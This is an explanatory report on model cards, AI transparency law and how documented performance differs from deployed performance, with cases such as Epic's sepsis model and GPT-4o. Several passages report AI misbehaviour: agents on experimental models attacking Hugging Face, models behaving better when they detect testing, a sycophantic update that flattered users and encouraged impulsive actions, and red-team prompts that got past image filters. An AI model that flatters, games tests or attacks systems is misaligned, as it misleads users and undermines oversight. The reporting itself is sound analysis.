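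The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance. It includes a Model Documentation Form, which specifies who may see each item.

| Who may see it | Information on the form |
|---|---|
| AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers | Supplier's legal name; model name and versions; release dates; any models it derives from; architecture; types of input and output; acceptable use policy; intended or prohibited uses; kinds of system it suits; types and sources of data; how the supplier processed the data |
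| AI Office and national authorities | Distribution channels; link to the licence; proof of authenticity; design of the model and its training, with reasons; how the supplier obtained and selected data; subjects, regions and languages in the data; checks for unsuitable sources and for bias; energy used in training; computation needed to run the model; methods of measurement |
| AI Office in detail, national authorities roughly | Number of parameters (downstream providers also get a rough range); amount of data; training time; computation used in training |
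| Downstream providers and, for some items, the AI Office | Ways to get access; type of licence; means of integration; required hardware and software; maximum input and output sizes; other assets on offer, such as code |

The form has no field for test results, which the 2018 model card was mainly meant to report. Suppliers of models with "systemic risk" have further documentation duties under a separate chapter of the Code. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

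Downstream providers also don't see which languages the training data contain or what the supplier did about bias. A Czech company that wants to build on a model would have to ask how much Czech its training data contain. Suppliers that sign the Code promise to answer such questions within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances, if the company needs the answer to understand the model's capabilities and limits. They may still protect trade secrets. A hospital that uses a finished chatbot is not a downstream provider and has no right to any of this information.

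The authorities don't receive the form automatically either. The AI Office must request specific items and give its legal basis and purpose, so a supplier's documentation may go unread until something prompts a request. The Office must keep the answers confidential. Signatories must keep old versions until ten years after the model's release. This resembles the FactSheet's version rule, except that customers can't see the old versions.

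Open-source models are mostly exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk, but their suppliers must still publish a training summary. The AI Accountability Lab could not find this summary for several Granite releases. If a company fine-tunes a model so extensively that it becomes the legal provider of the result, it has to document only its own changes, so anyone who wants the full history also needs the original supplier's documents.

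### High-risk systems and technical standards

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems come closer to what "Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed. They cover uses such as education, hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The supplier must write a technical file for the authorities, describing how it designed, trained and tested the system. It must also give deployers instructions for use that state the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups.

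The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until 2 December 2027, an employer that buys software for ranking job applicants has no right under these rules to see the software's error rates.

Suppliers will probably judge their own compliance for most uses. Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues (2023) expected this in *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI*, written when the Act was still a draft. They expected outside assessment to be compulsory only in critical fields such as medical technology. Elsewhere, the supplier would audit its own system and then apply the CE mark. This is the same approach as the supplier's declaration of conformity, except that the law now sets requirements to conform to.

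Brajovic and colleagues found those requirements too abstract for a company to know where to begin, because the technical standards with the details did not exist yet. They proposed four cards, covering the use case, the data, the model and its operation, and tried them on three applications. They also polled employees whose work the systems would affect. These employees mostly wanted to see for themselves whether the system worked by taking part in its development, which they cannot do by reading a card.

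International standards provide some of the missing detail. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, and an auditor can certify a company against it. Brajovic and colleagues left it out of their cards because it deals mostly with governance. ISO/IEC 12792 classifies the kinds of information a supplier might disclose about an AI system, so that suppliers can use the same headings to mean the same things. NIST has drafted material on documenting models and datasets as a starting point for a future standard, but neither this draft nor the two ISO/IEC standards set an acceptable error rate.

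### California and New York

SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. With roughly 3 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, IBM's granite-4.1-3b would have taken about 2.7 × 10^23 operations to train. That is about 1/370 of the threshold, so the law requires no report on it.

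The developer of a model above the threshold must publish a transparency report no later than the model's release. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, the report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can meet these requirements by publishing a system card that contains all the required information.

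A catastrophic risk here means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A supplier could meet all these requirements without publishing how often its model gives wrong medical advice.

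The large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can sue for. For the smallest company in this group, that is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller developers must publish the basic report, but the law sets no penalty if they don't. Publishing a model card six weeks after launch, as happened with Grok 4 in 2025, would now break the law for any model above the threshold.

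AB 2013 covers many more suppliers because it has no size threshold. Anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system released since January 2022 must post a summary of its training data, and must do so again after substantially modifying the system. In an early commentary, Sokhansanj considers the law modest on its face and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries.

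xAI sued instead. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels speech and is too vague. In its request to suspend the law, it warned that disclosure would "eviscerate" trade secret protection, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports. California replied that the law does not require companies to disclose trade secrets at all, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026). The case has since gone to appeal, where the Open Markets Institute has joined a brief in the law's defence. If California is right, suppliers have little to fear, but a novelist may be unable to tell from a summary whether a particular book was in the training data.

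New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that made it similar to California's SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

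### Allegations against OpenAI

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public allegation of a breach of SB 53. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The group said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level, against dangers such as a model sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI denied any breach, saying that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods and that it believed this one could not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

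OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and had explained its reading in the system card. It also said it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Whichever reading is right, a law that enforces suppliers' own promises gives them a reason to keep those promises vague.

In September, Midas made a second allegation, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. Even when a card is published on time, as the one for GPT-6 Astra was, people can still dispute whether it contains everything the law requires.

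California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an attack by AI agents rather than a missing report (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI had misled customers and the public by assuring them that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. A supplier's published description of its precautions can thus become evidence against it, which gives readers some reason to trust such descriptions.

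Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. The law's definitions help to explain why. Three of its four kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe on the scale described above. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A developer also has to issue a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others, and these models were still experimental. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it.

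### Predictive tools in American hospitals

A federal rule of January 2024 went further than SB 53 in specifying what a model's users should be able to see. It requires developers of federally certified health record software to give users 31 "source attributes" for any predictive tool they supply, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. These attributes amount to a compulsory model card, and include the tool's intended use, uses to avoid, its inputs, the developer's approach to fairness and measures of performance.

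The rule sets no minimum performance, and developers may mark some items as unavailable, including the results of outside validation. A hospital would then at least know that it had no outside results to rely on. In December 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing the requirement as part of a deregulation package. A hospital that wants this information even if the requirement is removed would be wise to write it into the purchase contract.

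### Public and confidential disclosure

A supplier can confidentially tell a regulator about an unfixed weakness without revealing it to attackers. California's SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Incident reports go to the same office, and both the summaries and the reports are exempt from California's public records law. NTIA favours a similar approach, in which everyone gets some information but only groups that can protect sensitive details receive them.

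Confidential reports help only if officials have the time and expertise to act on them, and outsiders can't easily judge whether they do. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will produce yearly reports on incidents, but the information will be anonymised and combined, so a deployer won't be able to use it to avoid an accident-prone supplier. Subpoenas don't guarantee useful information either. The attorney general served one on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

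More people can examine a document if it is public. Midas could make its first allegation because OpenAI's framework and system card were both public, which allowed it to compare them. Suppliers may redact the documents they publish under SB 53 to protect trade secrets or security, but they generally have to describe and justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years.

### Do mandates produce boilerplate?

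One objection to compulsory documentation is that suppliers will write the minimum. SB 53's basic report is open to this objection. A developer could nearly complete it by listing the languages its model supports, giving "general assistance" as the intended use and linking to its terms of service. Tyler Johnston, who founded Midas, said the law's rules on frameworks require little more than to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

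Whether a supplier can answer the EU form with stock phrases depends on the question. The recommended length for describing the model's architecture is 20 words, and "a transformer that predicts the next token" would fit most language models. But suppliers must give the energy used for training in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures. Most of the form's exact figures go only to the authorities, so buyers don't see them.

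Another reason to prefer fixed questions, according to NTIA, is that when suppliers choose their own headings, readers can't tell whether a supplier left a gap deliberately or doesn't know the answer. NTIA also suggests that the government could make disclosures easier to find, as it does for companies' financial filings through EDGAR, a public database.

The American Enterprise Institute defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), makes the related argument that governments should first make companies produce evidence and then check it, because regulating too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people unprotected. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has since joined OpenAI.

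Documentation gives the state something to enforce. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Enforcing that rule requires someone to find out that a statement is false. The Carnegie report therefore recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, because officials who can't test a model can confirm that the supplier has published a summary, but not that the summary is accurate.

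## Documented and deployed performance of prediction and detection models

Even properly tested and honestly reported results can mislead a deployer about how a model will perform. The same model can produce different results in use if true cases are rarer than in the supplier's test set or of a different kind, or if the deployer defines a true case differently or chooses another decision threshold.

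### Precision when true cases are rare

Precision depends on sensitivity, the false positive rate and prevalence:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)]

This is Chouldechova's formula, solved for precision. The table applies it to 100,000 cases screened by a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

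| Prevalence | True cases | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 2 | 50,000 | 45,000 | 500 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% |

A supplier that tested this detector on equal numbers of positive and negative cases could truthfully report 99% precision. If only one in a thousand of a deployer's cases was positive, precision would fall to about 8%, and reviewers would have to check about 12 flags to find each true case.

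Suppliers have a good reason to add extra positive cases to a test set. If one case in a thousand is positive, a test set of 10,000 contains about ten positives, too few to measure sensitivity well. A deployer should therefore put the card's sensitivity and false positive rate into the formula with its own prevalence. It can't do this if the card gives only precision or accuracy.

The area under the curve (AUC) doesn't reveal the problem either, because it doesn't depend on prevalence. For rare events, the false positive rate has to be extremely low. To reach 50% precision at a prevalence of one in a thousand, the invented detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.09%, roughly one-eleventh of its current 1%.

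### Different cases, definitions and thresholds

The calculation assumes that the model's sensitivity and false positive rate are the same in use as in the test, but dataset shift can change them. The inputs may change, as when a clinic buys a different camera or starts treating older patients. The relationship between the inputs and the outcome may also change. A fraud detector trained when thieves made a few large purchases will miss thieves who have switched to many small ones, even if fraud is no more common than before.

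The supplier and the deployer may also define the predicted outcome differently. Suppose a supplier counts a loan as defaulted after 90 days without a payment and a bank does so after 30. The bank will count more defaults that the model missed, even though the model's scores are the same. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI for sepsis, lists the case definition and prevalence among the factors that strongly influence a model's measured performance.

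A deployer may change a model's threshold, which changes both its sensitivity and its precision. In an article on sepsis alerts, Aquino describes a hospital that shows an alert at a score of 6% in its emergency department but 8% on its wards. A supplier's results for one threshold would not apply to both settings.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage the organs, is hard to recognise early, when treatment helps most. Epic Systems, an American supplier of health record software, offers hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic developed the first version on data from 405,000 patient encounters, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic's information sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

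Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 27,697 adults at Michigan's academic hospital. These patients had 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these hospitalisations (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.64), compared with 0.50 for random guessing.

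| At an alert threshold of 6 | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis prediction model missed 67% of sepsis cases even though it raised an alert in 18% of hospitalisations. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would still have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis. If they had re-evaluated patients every time the score exceeded 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have had to evaluate 109 patients per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

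Many of the correct alerts also gave doctors little new information. Only 183 of the hospitalisations with an alert, about one in 38, involved a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

### Why the two results differed

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, but billing practices vary between hospitals and departments. It also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened.

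Patients usually get blood cultures and antibiotics only once someone suspects an infection, so a model that relies on data reflecting that suspicion can look accurate yet identify sepsis too late to help. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), computer scientist Jenna Wiens says her team suspects that some of the tool's data reflect doctors' suspicions in this way.

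Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, given its definition of sepsis. The information sheet could therefore have been accurate for cases that doctors recognised and billed for, but a hospital buying an early warning system needed to know how well it detected sepsis before anyone had recognised it.

Epic disputed the study. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. A higher threshold would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed, and that its customers had "complete transparency" into the model.

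The argument about thresholds is fair with regard to the number of alerts, although a threshold of 6 was within the range Epic recommended. But a higher threshold can't catch any of the 1,709 cases the model missed at 6, and it would probably miss more. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUC, which takes every threshold into account.

Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which associated Epic's system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients but did not establish that the model caused the reduction. Mortality is a more important measure than AUC, and the Michigan study did not measure whether alerts prevented deaths.

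The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes widely varying results across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A likely reason is that very ill patients without sepsis can resemble patients with it. A cancer centre can't judge from a single AUC on an information sheet how well the model will work there.

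### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had retrained it, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. To make the sites comparable, they found the score at each site at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

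| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Score that catches 60% | Precision at that score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Epic's own tests had given an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the supplier's figures were close to the independent ones. At every site, the new version performed better than the old one, but most of its alerts were still wrong. MetroHealth had the best AUC but lower precision than Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. Thresholds also didn't transfer between sites. With Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

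The table also leaves out some of the hardest cases. Epic advises against relying on the score in a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that period. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the share of cases caught there from 60% to about 42%.

These health systems were already showing the alerts to staff, which could have inflated the model's measured performance. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis relies partly on such orders. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version was introduced, which makes a large effect less likely.

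Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by running the model without showing its scores to anyone. They applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 encounters at hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. The AUC was 0.85 with the CDC's surveillance definition, 0.89 with one common in research and 0.94 with one based on Medicare's quality rules. A supplier could therefore raise its reported AUC by 0.09 through its choice of definition. The first version's AUC at Michigan was at least 0.13 below Epic's figure. A difference in definitions could plausibly explain much of that gap, though the two versions may not respond to definitions in the same way.

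The choice of patients mattered even more. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and sepsis was very rare among them. Under the research definition, the AUC was 0.89 for all encounters but only 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. The results for admitted patients are more relevant to a hospital that wants alerts for its wards.

Evaluators can also count alerts in more than one way. Suppose the model raises an alert on Monday and the patient develops sepsis on Thursday. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that a common method takes each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset, so it ignores Monday's alert. The nurse who responded to that alert would consider it a false alarm.

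Tuttle and colleagues compared this method with one that judges each hour's prediction separately, using 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine in Massachusetts.

| | One result per hospitalisation | Every prediction |
|---|---:|---:|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Precision | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

In a simulation that muted alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do to spare staff from repeated alerts, the AUC fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance. Muting after an early false alarm can suppress a later, useful alert. Tufts had not retrained the model on its own patients, which may partly explain these results. Dutta and colleagues also scored individual predictions, using a retrained model and a somewhat different method, and found an AUC of 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours.

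Good results for the second version do not apply to hospitals that still use the first. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Eye screening in Thailand and India

Google developed a model to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes that can eventually lead to blindness, in photographs of the back of the eye. Thailand was a natural place to use it. According to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, the country has 1,500 ophthalmologists for about 4.5 million patients with diabetes. Half of these doctors work in Bangkok, and most patients live at least 100 kilometres from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists typically practise.

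In a test on existing Thai photographs, the model had a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 95.6% (a false positive rate of 4.4%) for moderate or worse disease. Such a test can't show what happens when a nurse has to take a new photograph in a busy clinic. To study this, Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020) found that social and environmental conditions affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work.

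Before clinics used the system, a nurse assessed each photograph and then sent it to an ophthalmologist for review. Beede and colleagues report that some nurses assessed the photographs better than others. The model's benefit would therefore vary between clinics even if its accuracy didn't. The benefit also depends on whether the photograph is good enough to grade. If it isn't, the clinic has to take another or refer the patient, who may then have to travel a long way.

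Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, examined 4,537 photographs, one per patient, from a programme that had screened more than 600,000 people. The model could not grade 20.9% of the photographs for retinopathy, while specialists could not grade 13.1%. Among patients over 60, the model could not grade 32.5%. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* cites a drop of about 20% in gradable images when screeners use handheld cameras without dilating the pupils.

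On the photographs it could grade, the model had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe or worse retinopathy. It graded the few severe or worse cases it missed as moderate, which was still enough for a referral. Its precision was 50.7%, almost exactly the value calculated from its sensitivity and specificity at a prevalence of 3.7%.

The clinics referred patients whose photographs the model could not grade, which avoided falsely clearing them but added to the specialists' workload. On these figures, the model's output would send at least 1,621 of the 4,537 patients to a specialist, including 947 because it could not grade their photographs. A buyer that planned its staffing from the sensitivity and specificity alone would expect far fewer referrals.

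Brant and colleagues included only photographs on which all three specialist graders reached a consensus, which probably removed some difficult cases. Several of the researchers worked for Google. Even so, they published results from routine use years after deployment, and believed they were the first to do so on this scale for an approved AI device in eye care.

*Effectiveness of AI-Based Tools in Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that a later study of patients during actual screening in Thailand's national programme found a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. The sensitivity is lower than in the earlier Thai test, but the later study measured detection of sight-threatening disease, so the difference doesn't prove that the model performed worse in use.

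### OpenAI's abuse-image classifier

In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The card has separate sections on offline evaluation, performance by demographic group and online evaluation. Offline evaluation uses stored images with known labels, so it can measure sensitivity. Online evaluation uses images that people are uploading, so prevalence is realistic, but testers can't know how many abuse images the classifier missed unless someone also checks the images it didn't flag.

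The most serious concern is the difference in detection rates between racial groups. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal detected about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. The racial categories are estimates, so the real gap may be larger.

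Because sensitivity doesn't depend on prevalence, a deployer should expect a similar gap if its images resemble the test images. Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the causes and show improvement. They also praise the company for publishing the figures, because competitors, whose classifiers may have the same problem, publish no model cards. Their co-writer Margaret Mitchell led the original model card proposal.

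OpenAI compared the classifier with its existing tool on images uploaded by users, and estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about the same number of abuse images (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings*, 2026). If the existing tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abuse, reviewers using the classifier would have only about 520 images to check to find the same 100, and precision would rise from 10% to about 19%.

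However, a deployer can't work out its reviewers' workload from this comparison, because a rise in precision from 1% to 2% would also count as roughly doubling. Knowing that the new tool finds the same number of images as the old one isn't enough to work out how many images both tools miss, or whether they miss more in some groups.

Three companies that tried the classifier early each reported a different kind of result. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images, a measure of precision. SafetyKit reported that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which is its sensitivity for one type of image. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but that figure also depends on the company's rules for banning users.

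Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* reports that fewer than five classifiers for previously unknown child sexual abuse images are commercially available, so deployers have few alternatives to compare. An ordinary buyer also can't assemble its own test set, because possessing such images is a crime in most places. Published results therefore matter more for these classifiers than for a sepsis model, which a hospital can test on its own records.

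### Downloadable models with the same name

Many engineers rely on an open-weight model's published accuracy or familiar name, although anyone who downloads the model can test it. Montes, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Discrepancies among Pre-trained Deep Neural Networks*, compared 36 well-known image-classifier designs across four online collections. For 35 of them, they compared the reported accuracies on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. In 12 cases, the highest and lowest figures for models of the same name differed by more than 0.96 percentage points. The largest gap was 2.62 points, or about 1,310 of the 50,000 test photographs.

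A gap of this size can change which of two models is the better choice. The 152-layer version of ResNet V1 is normally more accurate than the 101-layer version. But the Keras collection reported 76.6% accuracy for its 152-layer version, while Torchvision reported 77.37% for its 101-layer version. An engineer who chose the larger Keras model for its accuracy would have got a slower and less accurate model than Torchvision's smaller one.

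Some models did not match their names. The ONNX collection offered SqueezeNet 1.1 under the name SqueezeNet 1.0, although the two need very different amounts of computation. Torchvision's AlexNet had 64 filters in its first layer, while the original paper describes 96. Keras also changed the design of ResNet V2 50, but reported slightly higher accuracy than ONNX with about 15% less computation.

Montes and colleagues used the reported accuracies without rerunning the tests. Their results show that models with the same name can differ in quality, but do not show that any collection overstated its accuracy. They recommended that other researchers check the claims by measurement.

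Retraining a model from a published design adds further uncertainty because some steps in training involve chance. Montes and colleagues cite earlier research in which accuracy varied by up to 10.8% between training runs with identical settings. A company that trains its own copy can't assume the copy will match the accuracy on the original's card, and should test the copy it intends to use.

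## Documented and deployed performance of general-purpose models

A hospital that repeats a supplier's test of a sepsis model knows roughly what it is comparing, but a customer who tests a general-purpose model may not. The supplier may have tested a version it never released, or given the model more computing time than customers get. Its tests may miss a fault that users notice within days. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. These problems can occur even without the dataset shift that affects medical models.

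### Scores from versions that users could not get

When Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised second place on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers to their own question and vote for the better one. The second-place entry was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. Its answers were longer and had more emojis than those of the downloadable version. LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd.

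Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, and said it tried many custom variants. It denied training its models on test questions. LMArena replied that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to please voters. An engineer who read only the ranking would have expected a much more popular model than the one Meta released.

OpenAI's o3 is a less clear case. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. No other model had exceeded 2% at the time. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch measured the released model's score at about 10%.

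OpenAI had said in December that the high score required a large amount of computing time, and had also shown a lower score close to Epoch's later result. An OpenAI employee said the released version was optimised for speed and everyday use. Epoch added that the two tests may have used different problems, because its set had grown from 180 to 290. Given these differences, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the drop came from the model itself. OpenAI had also funded FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems, but did not make this widely known until after the announcement.

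### Settings and safeguards

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, already had filters like Fable 5.1's. They passed risky requests about cybersecurity and biology to Claude Opus 4.8. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a summary of the system card, Anthropic told users whenever this happened and expected it in fewer than 5% of interactions. But most of the test results in the card came from Mythos 5, the same model without those restrictions.

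How much the filters affect a customer depends on its work. Suppose the newer model completes 80% of a company's tasks and the older one 60%. If the filters divert 5% of the tasks to the older model, the company gets 79% of them completed and will hardly notice the difference. A security firm that has half its tasks diverted gets 70% completed. Anthropic said Fable 5.1's filters would still block some harmless requests, though fewer than Fable 5's had at launch.

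Fable 5 also had a safeguard that, without telling the user, limited the model's ability on tasks that involved developing advanced language models. It affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic. An affected user might have concluded that the model was bad at the task. Two days after the launch, Anthropic recorded in the card's list of changes that it had altered how this safeguard worked.

Customers choose some settings themselves, such as how much a model reasons before it answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that most people find easy and required correct answers on repeated tries. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions at high effort and 55.1% at low effort. On questions about images, it scored 69.9% at high effort and 66.8% at low effort. The drop in score at low effort also varies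 between similar models. GPT-6 Astra lost 2.5 points overall, while GPT-6.2 Astra lost at least 18.

Suppliers usually advertise scores at high effort, so a deployer that chooses a cheaper, lower-effort setting should run its own test. The highest setting doesn't always give the best results. Anthropic corrected the Fable 5 card to say that the model had done best at "high" rather than "max" effort on Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending machine business.

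### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. It later said the update had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Before release, the update scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so there was no figure to support them. OpenAI released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

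The user trial could not have established whether the model was sycophantic, because people often enjoy being agreed with. OpenAI's explanation of the sycophancy centres on the same problem. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, probably weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI afterwards added sycophancy to its launch tests and said it would block a launch over behaviour problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the test scores were good. It also promised to give testers' impressions more weight, let some users try models early, and announce even subtle updates. That August it reported that GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 on its sycophancy test, 64% lower than GPT-4o's 0.145. In early measurements of real use, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users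 and 75% less common among paying users. The test result agreed fairly well with these measurements, but OpenAI had added the test only after learning that it needed to check for sycophancy.

Some tests deliberately differ from ordinary use. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images and counted how many got past its filters.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
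|---|---:|---:|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Rule-breaking images that the filters missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
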